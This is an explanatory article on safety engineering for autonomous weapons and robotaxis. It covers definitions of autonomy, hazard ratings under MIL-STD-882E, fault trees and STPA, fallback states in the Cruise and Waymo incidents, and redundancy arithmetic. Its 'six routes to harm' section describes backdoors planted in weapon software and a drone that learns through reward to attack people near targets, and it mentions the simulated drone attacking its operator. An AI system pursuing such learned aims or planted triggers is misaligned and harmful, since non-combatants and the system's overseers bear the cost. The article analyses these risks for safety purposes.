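# Safety engineering for autonomous weapons and vehicles: redundancy, kill switches, simulation and restricted access

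## How an autonomous system can come to harm the wrong people

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a person. Loitering munitions, for example, are armed drones that circle over an area until their sensors detect a target, then dive into it. Some air-defence guns and missile batteries are also autonomous, because incoming missiles arrive too fast for a crew to judge each one. Developers of these weapons, like developers of driverless cars and uncrewed aircraft, try to anticipate how a system may fail and decide how it should behave when it does. They duplicate critical parts, put locks on weapon release, add independent monitors and remote kill switches, test the software in many simulated runs, and restrict who can change it.

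In a weapon, much of this effort goes towards protecting non-combatants, people whom nobody may lawfully attack, such as civilians and fighters who are wounded or have surrendered. International humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026. It obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In the same month, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, gave an expert group two more years to work on an instrument and left open whether it will be legally binding. For now, much of the protection depends on national policy and engineering. How much engineering can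 achieve depends on why a system harms the wrong people, and the possible causes have little in common.

The military systems at issue are loitering munitions, uncrewed combat aircraft, and air-defence guns and missiles. Robotaxis (driverless taxis) and industrial robots are included because they use many of the same safeguards and investigators examine their accidents in public. Military evidence is thinner. A 2021 United Nations report described attacks on supply convoys and retreating fighters in Libya by the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, without a data connection between operator and munition. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted fully autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, and the case still serves as an example of how hard it is to decide which weapons count as fully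 autonomous. Civil experience is a limited guide to military systems, because a robotaxi seldom faces an enemy who wants it to fail, and it can usually stop when something goes wrong.

### Who selects the target

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does without human input. A remotely operated drone may leave every targeting decision to its operator, while some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence at all. From the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone could detect and attack radar transmitters by itself, and Just Security counts it as arguably autonomous under the American definition. That definition dates from November 2012, when the Federation of American Scientists reported it, and the U.S. Department of Defense kept the wording almost intact in its 2023 policy directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Opponents of the weapons use a similar test.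 *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, describes systems that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input".

The Department of Defense distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether the operator or the weapon selects the target. An operator who picks out one tank, or one particular column of tanks, has selected the target, and a weapon that then homes in on it is semi-autonomous. If the operator activates a weapon against tanks in general, the weapon's software selects the target, so the weapon is autonomous. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), a draft from the CCW's expert group, takes the same view that a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human operator has set the parameters of the target.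 Whoever activates such a weapon may not know precisely which object it will strike, or when and where.

The distinction can become unclear during a single flight. Just Security describes a case in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. If the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, it is uncertain whether the drones may search for them one at a time or whether the human's choice of target no longer applies.

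People can also keep different degrees of control over the attack itself. With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon attacks without approval, and a person watching can only abort. With no human in either position, nobody can approve or abort an attack once the weapon is active. These roughly match the Pentagon's categories of semi-autonomous, operator-supervised autonomous and autonomous weapons. The difference matters most when the person does nothing, whether from distraction, overload or a dead radio, because a weapon that needs approval then holds its fire, while one that doesn't goes ahead with the attack.

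Human approval can also fail to prevent harm because the situation may change before the munition arrives. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep pursuing a target a human had selected after the data link failed, when nobody could call off the attack.

How much control an operator has may depend on instructions as much as on hardware. The American arms company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can carry out a whole mission by themselves. Yet an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security. Commanders can lift such a restriction much more easily than they can build a new weapon. The United Nations expert group chose a test that does not depend on such restrictions. Its chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded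 in September 2026 that the group's description covers what a system "is capable of" doing, whatever purpose its designers had in mind. By that test an Altius would probably count as autonomous however its operators run it. The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records in den Bosch telling delegates that the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries were behind it.

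American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase with no agreed definition. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this does not require a human in the loop, though many people assume it does. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. The doctrine contrasts current systems, in which a human initiates actions, with future ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move humans from in the loop to on the loop. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News report published by NDTV, also quotes a Pentagon official who insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

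### Faults, failures and hazards

A *fault* is a defect inside a system, such as a cracked lens, a loose connector or a wrong line of code. A *failure* occurs when the system no longer does its job as intended. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to death, injury or damage. A dead camera on a robotaxi, for example, is a fault. It doesn't cause a failure if other sensors cover the same view, but if they don't and the car stops detecting pedestrians on its left side, the car has failed. That failure is a serious hazard on a busy street but hardly one in a locked depot.

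A hazard can also arise when every part is working, because the designers did not anticipate a situation the system encounters. Redundant parts don't help in this case, since they would behave the same way. The U.S. Department of Defense's definition of failure covers such cases because it includes any inability of the system "to perform as intended or designed". The causes it lists include malfunctions, coding errors, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

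Weapons are meant to kill and damage, which makes it harder to define a hazard. The more useful term is *unintended engagement*, the use of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not intend to attack. The American definition includes collateral damage only when it exceeds what the law of war and the commander's intent allow, and it excludes attacks on civilians that a commander orders deliberately. Safeguards against malfunction do not prevent harm when the system correctly carries out such an order, and the routes to harm described below exclude that case.

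### Six routes to harm

The most common cause is *misidentification*, in which software classifies a non-combatant as a target. A loitering munition sent against armoured vehicles might attack a tractor because the two look alike through an infrared camera. People are harder to classify than vehicles because their legal status can change suddenly. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands becomes a non-combatant, but his uniform and heat signature stay the same. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) has proposed a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning objects such as tanks that are military regardless of how they are being used. Under such a rule, the software would not have to judge whether a person is surrendering, but it would still have to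 distinguish armoured vehicles from tractors.

In a *boundary breach*, the system attacks outside the area or time period its commander set. A munition with a faulty navigation receiver might search a village while its software calculates that it is over a trench line two kilometres away. It may misidentify targets no more often than usual, but the commander may have accepted that error rate only because the permitted area held no civilians.

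*Lost link* is the loss of the radio connection between a system and its operator, which leaves the operator unable to correct the system. For example, an operator might approve a strike on a parked truck, lose the link, and be unable to call off the strike when a family walks up to the truck. Jamming makes lost links common in war, and some developers design weapons to keep working without a connection. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators selected the final target groups, but the drones could adjust their flight paths and identify and prioritise targets after losing the signal. Russia's V2U munition can reportedly find, select and attack targets without an operator.

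An enemy can also cause the harm by taking over the commands a system receives (*hijacking*) or by feeding its sensors false information (*deception*). For instance, counterfeit satellite-navigation signals could bring a drone down on a block of flats instead of an airfield.

*Development tampering* happens earlier, in the development pipeline (the data, code, training, build and update steps that produce the software). A contractor's employee might plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger) so that the weapon attacks any vehicle with a certain painted symbol. Harmful code can now also enter the pipeline without anyone planting it, because AI tools write some of the code. Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according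 to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

The last route is *unintended learned behaviour*, in which training leaves the system pursuing something its designers did not intend. Suppose developers train a drone in simulation and reward it for each missile launcher it destroys. If people in the simulation often drive launchers away before the drone can strike, the drone may learn to attack anyone who approaches one, because that raises its score. The widely repeated story of a simulated drone that attacked its own operator describes this kind of harm, though it comes from a thought experiment and not a test.

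Only some of these routes resemble a machine "turning on" people. In misidentification, boundary breach and lost link, the system is still carrying out its operator's task, but with a wrong classification, in the wrong place or without supervision. A weapon that has been hijacked, contains a backdoor or has learned an unintended aim looks different from outside, because it may use force against non-combatants as though they were its intended targets. In a hijacking, the harmful aim comes from an enemy, and with a backdoor it comes from whoever planted it. Only in unintended learned behaviour does the harmful aim originate in the AI, without any person wanting it. Misidentification may also come from a learned model, but the error is then about what an object is, and the aim is still the one the operator set.

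Deception fits this division least well. To the software, a decoy causes an ordinary misidentification, but an opponent chooses the error and will repeat whatever works. A low error rate on a test range where nobody is trying to deceive the system is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on the battlefield.

Official thinking developed around the older routes to harm. The causes of failure that FAS quoted from the 2012 directive include human error, lost communications, cyber-attack, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming and spoofing (sending false signals). The 2023 version repeats them almost unchanged. Neither list includes aims that arise in training, although the 2023 text calls elsewhere for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" during tests. The omission would have mattered little in 2012, because a weapon that homes on radar signals by a fixed rule has no learned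 aims to go wrong. The risk arises only as developers hand more of the mission to trained models.

These routes to harm can also occur together. Jamming may cut a munition's communications link and disrupt its navigation, so that it leaves its assigned area and encounters civilian vehicles unlike anything in its training data. An investigator could classify such an incident in several ways.

### The safeguards and the routes they address

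None of the usual safeguards covers all six routes. The matches below are approximate.

| Safeguard | How it works | Routes it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Spare sensors, computers or radios take over when one breaks. | Boundary breach, lost link, and misidentification due to a broken sensor |
| Safe state | When something fails, the system enters a condition that its designers chose beforehand, such as weapon locked or vehicle stopped. | Boundary breach, lost link |
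| Interlock | A device blocks weapon release until set conditions hold, such as a position inside the permitted area. | Boundary breach, hijacking, unintended learned behaviour |
| Runtime monitor | A simple, separately built component checks the main controller and overrides it when it is about to break a limit. | Boundary breach, unintended learned behaviour |
| Kill switch | A person stops or disables the system, usually by radio. | Misidentification, boundary breach and unintended learned behaviour, while the link holds |
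| Heartbeat | The system enters its safe state when a regularly repeated signal stops arriving. | Lost link |
| Simulation campaign | Developers put the software through a planned series of simulated runs to find failures and estimate how often they occur. | Misidentification, unintended learned behaviour |
| Restricted access | Developers limit and record who can change the data, the code and the trained model. | Development tampering, and hijacking by means of a false update |

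Several of these safeguards are partly software, so someone with enough access to the development pipeline could weaken the interlock and the monitor along with the controller they are meant to restrain.

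## Choosing the state a system falls back to when something fails

Developers rate a system's hazards before choosing safeguards. The American armed forces do this with a common standard, MIL-STD-882E, which they apply to systems ranging from vehicles to missiles. Safe states are harder to standardise because shutting down is not safe for every system. A weapon can lock, but an aircraft cannot safely switch off in mid-air, and a stopped car can block an ambulance.

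### Rating a hazard

The Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012) covers hardware and software from design to disposal. Engineers identify each hazard, rate its risk, choose remedies and check that they work. An official then formally accepts whatever risk remains. The standard also describes more detailed analyses, such as one for several systems working together, but a contractor must do these only if the contract names them.

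A risk rating combines severity with probability. A hazard is *catastrophic* (category 1) if it could kill or permanently disable someone, or cause at least $10 million of damage. *Critical* hazards (2) could cause a permanent partial disability or put three or more people in hospital, *marginal* ones (3) could make someone miss a day's work, and *negligible* ones (4) could cause only milder injuries. Probability runs from A (frequent) to F (eliminated). An appendix gives example figures, in which "remote" means between one in a thousand and one in a million, and "improbable" means anything rarer. A new autonomous weapon seldom has enough of a record for such figures. Engineers should then rely on the verbal descriptions, such as "unlikely, but possible", according to a briefing published by the NDIA, an American defence industry association.

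The standard's matrix turns each combination into a level of risk:

| Probability | Catastrophic (1) | Critical (2) | Marginal (3) | Negligible (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (A) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (B) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (C) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote (D) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (E) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

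Suppose a loitering munition's software can mistake a tractor for an armoured vehicle and send the munition diving into it. The driver could die, so the hazard is catastrophic. If tests suggest that the mistake happens once in 2,000 flights, its probability is remote by the example figures, and the hazard is coded 1D, a serious risk.

That rating describes a single munition, so an army that launched 10,000 of them would expect about five such attacks. The severity category doesn't reflect the number of victims either, since a hazard that could kill one farmer and one that could kill a busload of passengers are both rated catastrophic. But the matrix rates every potentially fatal hazard as at least medium risk, however improbable it is, unless developers eliminate it.

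The level of risk determines who may accept it. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept medium and low risks, but a more senior programme executive must accept serious risks, and the service's acquisition chief must accept high ones. Organisations can adapt the risk matrix with formal approval. At Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a U.S. Air Force test centre, hazards that the standard rates as medium risk count as low risk, and a squadron commander can accept them. A fatal but improbable hazard would therefore be a low risk there.

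### Remedies, and how closely to check the software

The standard ranks remedies in order of preference. For the munition, they might look like this:

1. **Eliminate the hazard by design.** The munition attacks only an object that an operator has picked out, so its software never chooses between tractors and tanks.
2. **Alter the design to reduce the risk.** The developer restricts the munition to targets that look unlike anything civilian, such as warships, or fits a smaller warhead.
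3. **Add engineered safety features.** An interlock blocks attacks outside a set area, or the operator can call off the attack after launch.
4. **Add warnings.** The control screen alerts the operator when the software is unsure what it has detected.
5. **Rely on procedures and training.** Commanders use the munition only where they expect no civilians.

Remedies near the top of the list depend less on people noticing a problem and reacting correctly, but they also tend to reduce military usefulness more. For example, an army that buys an autonomous munition because jamming cuts its radio links will be reluctant to require an operator to pick out each target.

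Engineers can't estimate how often software will fail as they can for a valve or a battery. A software error recurs whenever the same conditions arise, and nobody knows in advance how often that will be. The standard therefore uses the amount of control the software has instead of the probability of failure. This *software control category*, combined with the severity of the hazard, determines how thoroughly developers must check the program. The table shows the requirements for a hazard that could kill someone.

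| Software control category | What the software does | What developers must analyse, besides safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hardware, and nobody and nothing else can intervene in time to prevent harm | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
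| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that a person or another system must complete, with independent protection against each known hazard | Requirements, architecture and design |
| 4. Influential | Supplies information that operators use, without requiring them to act to avoid an accident | Requirements and architecture |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls hazardous hardware nor supplies safety information | Nothing, once safety engineers have confirmed the category |

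"Autonomous" means something different here than in weapons policy. A program that opens a valve could belong in category 1, even though it selects no targets, if nothing else could close the valve in time.

If nobody can stop the munition during its final dive, the software that commits it to the dive belongs in category 1. If an operator must press a button to complete each attack, and independent protections are in place, the same software may move to category 3. Developers then no longer have to analyse the code itself. This is reasonable if the operator examines each target, but an operator who approves whatever the software proposes adds very little protection to make up for the reduced checking.

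These rules suit trained models poorly. NDIA's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012) explains that the software section draws on a 2010 Pentagon handbook and a NATO publication. Both predate the widespread use of deep learning. Engineers can read every line of the program that runs a neural network and still not know whether the network will confuse a tractor with a tank, because that depends on millions of numerical weights set during training. The Department of Defense's *DoD Releases Updated Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* later announced a more specific guide for programme managers, which includes an assessment of AI and autonomy in uncrewed systems.

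The standard has changed little since 2012. Its one amendment, Change 1, came out on 27 September 2023 as part of a Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm. The plan called for safety reviews of future weapons to consider features such as rendering a weapon safe, aborting an attack after launch and adjusting the size of the explosion. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, explained that the amendment added a definition of civilian harm and required developers to include any requirements for reducing it in a system's specifications. Developers must now also pass any such requirements on to subcontractors. Hales's list of changes doesn't mention the severity categories, the matrix or the software rules, and the amendment gave no method for estimating how often a weapon would hit civilians.

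A fuller revision, MIL-STD-882F, does not appear to have been issued. DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024) reports that the working group responsible for the standard had found 62 gaps in it by October 2024. The Air Force would publish revision F, in stages, only if the group recommended keeping the standard and the Defense Standardization Council agreed. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a commercial catalogue entry, still listed Change 1 as the current edition in June 2026, and the catalogue showed nothing newer in September.

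### Fault trees and STPA

Engineers can rate only the hazards they have thought of, and they need to know how each one could arise. Fault trees and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) are two methods for tracing those causes.

Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed fault trees in the early 1960s to study how a Minuteman nuclear missile might launch by accident. The analyst starts with the harmful event at the top and works down through its possible causes. An *OR gate* means any one of the causes below it is enough, while an *AND gate* means all of them must occur.

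For the loitering munition, the top event could be "the munition hits a civilian vehicle". An AND gate below it joins two conditions, that the software commits to attacking the vehicle and that nobody stops the attack. The software might commit because it misidentifies the vehicle or because a navigation fault has taken the munition outside its assigned area, so an OR gate joins these causes. Another OR gate joins the reasons why nobody stops the attack, such as a failed radio link, a distracted operator or a broken abort receiver.

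Engineers then look for *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of causes that produce the top event, such as misidentification together with a dead radio link. A cut set with a single member deserves particular attention because one fault is enough to cause the harm. For example, if a single power supply feeds both the navigation unit and the abort receiver, its failure could send the munition into the wrong area and prevent the operator from stopping it. Given a probability for each cause, engineers can also calculate how likely the top event is.

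A fault tree is less useful when nothing has broken. STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the commands in a system. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. For the munition, this would show the commander instructing the operator, the operator sending commands to the software, and the software steering the drone, with information flowing back at each stage. The analyst then considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

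- **A necessary command is missing.** The operator doesn't abort the attack when a family walks up to the target.
- **A command is given when it is unsafe.** The software commits to an attack although the vehicle is a tractor.
- **A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.** The operator aborts after the munition has become unable to turn away.
- **A command stops too soon or lasts too long.** The munition leaves its holding pattern before the operator has finished checking the area.

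Finally, the analyst asks why a controller, whether a person or a program, might give each unsafe command. Often the controller has a false picture of the situation. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. This could have happened even if every weapon worked perfectly. A fault tree would include outdated target data only if the analyst had already thought of it, whereas STPA requires the analyst to examine each controller's picture of the situation and ask how it could be wrong.

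STPA gives no probabilities, and its analysis of a complex system can list hundreds of unsafe commands without showing which matter most. Its control diagram may also leave out shared physical parts, such as the power supply in the earlier example. It cannot predict which objects a trained model will confuse. STPA and fault trees work best together, because STPA adds hazards to the list and a fault tree shows which combinations of faults lead to them.

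### What counts as safe

Once developers know how a system can fail, they have to choose what it should do instead. Factory machinery offers the clearest rules. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways of stopping:

- **Category 0** cuts the power to the motors immediately, and the machine comes to rest however it can.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop under power, then cuts the power.
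- **Category 2** also brings it to a controlled stop, but leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, so that no stray command can restart the motors. A saw can use category 0 if its blade stops quickly. A robot arm holding a heavy part may need category 1, because it could drop the part or swing out of control if it lost power while moving.

These categories assume that a machine without power is harmless, which isn't true of an aircraft in flight. Cutting power to a quadcopter makes it fall on whatever is below. A large uncrewed aircraft therefore has to be fail-operational, at least in its flight controls, so that it can keep flying until it lands or reaches an empty area. Its safe state is a sequence of actions, each of which needs some part of the aircraft to keep working.

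Locking the weapon works well for a gun on a ground robot, but a loitering munition that calls off its attack is still in the air with an explosive warhead and limited fuel or battery power. It could return to its operators, crash in an empty field or blow itself up at altitude. Returning may endanger its own side if the warhead is still armed, a crash could leave an unexploded warhead for a farmer or child to find, and self-destruction scatters fragments. Mechanical devices in the fuze, which keep the warhead from exploding until certain conditions are met, reduce some of these dangers, but designers still have to decide where the drone should go.

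Locking a weapon when something fails can still lead to deaths. An air-defence gun that shuts down at the first sign of a sensor fault protects a passing airliner, but it leaves the crew of its own ship exposed to incoming missiles. Whether locking is safe depends on which group is in greater danger, and that can change within minutes. Some developers therefore use several fallback states. For instance, the gun might first hand target selection to its crew, and lock completely only if the fault gets worse.

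### When a robotaxi's safe state caused the harm

The usual safe state for a driverless car is stopped, preferably at the side of the road, because a car left in a traffic lane may cause another collision. Stopping is normally sensible, but two failures in San Francisco show how it can go wrong.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked hard but struck her, then stopped with her trapped underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour (12 kilometres per hour). She survived with serious injuries.

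Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to reconstruct the crash, found that a side camera had captured the woman's feet and lower legs throughout the manoeuvre, but the software had not kept track of her. The brakes, steering and motors did what the software commanded, so adding backups for them would not have helped. In STPA terms, the pull-over command, which is safe after many collisions, was unsafe after this one because the software's model of what lay under the car was wrong.

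California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of misrepresenting the crash, because Cruise had not told the department about the dragging. In November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their collision software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

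Stopping in place also has dangers, especially when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left traffic lights dark across much of the city. Robotaxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, are designed to treat a junction with dark signals as one where every driver must stop and take turns. Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from a remote worker of what its sensors detect before it proceeds.

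So many cars asked remote workers for help at the same time that the workers fell behind, according to Waymo. Some cars waited at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day. It also reported that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals during the outage, so most of the encounters ended well. Waymo said it would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would hesitate less at dark junctions.

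This can happen without any car malfunctioning. Stopping briefly to ask for help is a good choice for one car on an ordinary day, when a remote worker can answer within seconds. The power cut affected every junction in an area, so many cars needed help from the same small group of workers. San Francisco's fire department had already complained in 2023 about robotaxis stopping in the way of fire engines and ambulances, which people may need most during a power cut. Developers therefore have to judge whether a fallback state is safe for the whole fleet as well as for each vehicle.

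The same applies to weapons. A procedure designed for one armed drone might send it to a set recovery point when it loses contact with its operator. If jamming cuts off a hundred armed drones that share that recovery point, all of them will fly there.

### What American policy requires of a weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires a weapon to complete its attack within time, area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement". A weapon that has lost its radio link cannot obtain that input, so it must terminate the engagement.

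This is stricter than the 2012 version, which mentioned a time limit but not a geographic one. However, the revision dropped a sentence requiring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they would not start choosing their own targets after losing communications. A weapon designed to choose its own targets in that situation would now count as autonomous and would normally need approval from senior officials. The change may therefore matter little in practice, although it replaces an explicit design rule with an approval process.

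A weapon can follow the directive's fallback rule and terminate its attack only if it detects that it has broken a limit, and a munition with a faulty navigation receiver may not detect this. The directive also does not specify what a weapon should do after it terminates an attack, so the developer has to choose between landing, crashing and self-destruction.

After a system's first operational tests, the directive requires developers to test each new or revised operating state, such as searching, attacking or holding. If they change how the weapon moves from one state to another, the whole system may need testing again. Testing these transitions matters because a fallback can fail during one, as Cruise's did when the car went from standing still to pulling over.

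Three senior officials must check that a weapon's design follows the fallback rule before formal development begins, and three must approve the weapon again before it enters service. Several types of weapon are exempt from these reviews, including supervised systems that defend ships, bases and vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Weapons that skip the reviews must still follow the fallback rule, but the senior officials don't check that they do. Outsiders can't easily judge how well the reviews work because the Pentagon has said little about how it applies them to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

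These measures are meant to prevent unintended engagements, but the definition of that term is open to criticism. It depends on what commanders and operators intended, which is clear enough when a munition sent against tanks hits a tractor but less clear in the case of the Iranian school. Someone apparently meant to strike that building, believing it was a military facility. The definition might not cover the attack if read literally, because the building was the intended target, though a broader reading would cover it because nobody intended to attack a school. A definition based on whether the victims were non-combatants would avoid this ambiguity, but it would also count civilian deaths that the law of war permits as incidental to a lawful attack.

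Intention is also vague when the weapon chooses the target. A commander who activates a munition against "vehicles in this valley" may have formed no intention about a particular pickup truck before the munition destroys it. Broader instructions mean that fewer attacks count as unintended, so a developer could make a weapon seem safer by describing its targets more loosely.

The directive doesn't set an acceptable rate of unintended engagements either. It defines minimising failures as reducing such attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and explicitly rules out achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. This is reasonable, because a weapon that never fires is useless. But without a number or a method for choosing one, two review panels could reach opposite decisions from the same test results.

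CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have been published. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, had written to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced human judgement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first, though he would like Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force. A Senate defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress.

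In a memorandum on counter-drone weapons signed on 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred the armed services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk", according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. He also told commanders to weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the weapon. Delay can kill soldiers whose base has no defence against drones, but deciding what counts as a material change is difficult. A retrained model may run on the same hardware, for the same purpose, and still confuse objects that the old model distinguished.

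## Redundancy, and why duplicated parts fail together

A system can lock its weapon or keep flying after a fault only if some part of it still works, so developers use redundancy, fitting spares for critical parts. Spares protect well against random failures, because two batteries seldom fail in the same minute, but poorly against a *common-cause failure*, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Two batteries in the same overheated compartment may well fail together, and two computers running the same faulty program will usually make the same error.

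### Duplicate channels and voting

A *channel* is a set of parts that can do a whole job alone, such as a position sensor, a computer and the wiring to a weapon lock. If two channels disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Detecting the disagreement is enough when the system has a safe state it can switch to. In the 1980s, Swedish State Railways used two separate programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red whenever the programs' results differed, according to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

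An aircraft's flight controls cannot simply stop when their channels disagree. With three channels, designers can use *two-out-of-three voting*, in which the system acts on the output that at least two channels produce. The flight is then unaffected if one channel fails, but if two fail in the same way, they outvote the working one. This happened on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 in November 2014, when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors froze at similar readings. The flight computers rejected the working third sensor and pushed the nose down until the crew regained control.

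Those sensors had *identical redundancy*, in which the channels are copies of one another. In *dissimilar redundancy*, the channels do the same job by different means. A drone with three satellite-navigation receivers of the same model can still navigate if one antenna breaks, but a jammer can disable all three. If the drone also has an inertial unit, which calculates position from the drone's own movements, it still has a second source during jamming. However, the inertial unit becomes less accurate over time, and developers must design, test and maintain two kinds of equipment.

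### Surer stopping, more false stops

Redundancy can help a system stop or keep going, but these aims conflict. Suppose a munition has two channels that check its position, and either one can lock the weapon. The weapon stays unlocked outside its permitted area only if both channels fail, but a fault in either can lock it needlessly. Designers could instead require both channels to signal for a lock. Needless locks would become rare, but a single failed channel would leave the munition able to attack outside its permitted area.

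Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*. If any *k* of *n* channels can stop a system, it can still stop after *n* − *k* of them have failed, but *k* false signals will stop it needlessly. The table shows the effect if each channel misses one necessary stop in 1,000 and causes one false stop in 1,000 missions, and all failures are independent.

| Channels that must call for a stop | System misses a necessary stop | System stops needlessly |
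|---|---|---|
| The only channel | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 500 |
| Both of two | About 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Any two of three | About 1 in 330,000 | About 1 in 330,000 |

Two-out-of-three voting does well on both counts but needs a third channel. That adds weight, cost and power consumption, which matter on a munition that a soldier carries in a backpack and uses once.

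False stops can also be dangerous. Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that inflates while someone is driving, and warn that false alarms reduce people's confidence in a safety system. A crew whose air-defence gun keeps locking for no reason has a strong motive to bypass the lock.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

The one-in-a-million figure comes from multiplying 1/1,000 by 1/1,000. This is valid only if the failure of one channel makes the failure of the other no more likely. Engineers often allow for shared causes with the *beta-factor model*, the most common model of its kind according to Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*. For two similar channels, the probability that both fail when the system needs them is approximately:

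**P(both fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]²**

- *p* is the probability that one channel fails, from any cause.
- *β* (beta) is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause shared with the other channel.
- *βp* is the probability that a shared cause disables both channels.
- *(1 − β)p* is the probability that one channel fails for a reason of its own. The formula squares it because both channels must fail separately.

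Suppose *p* is 1 in 1,000 and 10% of failures share a cause. The first term is then 1 in 10,000, and the second is less than 1 in a million. Both channels fail about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often as they would if they were independent. Nearly all the risk comes from the shared cause, so adding a third channel would still leave the system failing about once in 10,000 times, even if any one of the three were enough to keep it working. Halving *β* would roughly halve that figure.

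*β* is hard to estimate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, provides a checklist of about 40 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training. The answers give values between 0.5% and 5% for the electronics that make decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices, such as valves, that carry out the action. These values may be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance reports from six oil and gas installations. They suggested values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with the 5% to 7% that an industry handbook had assumed. Results varied widely between sites, and some sites had no shared failures in certain types of equipment.

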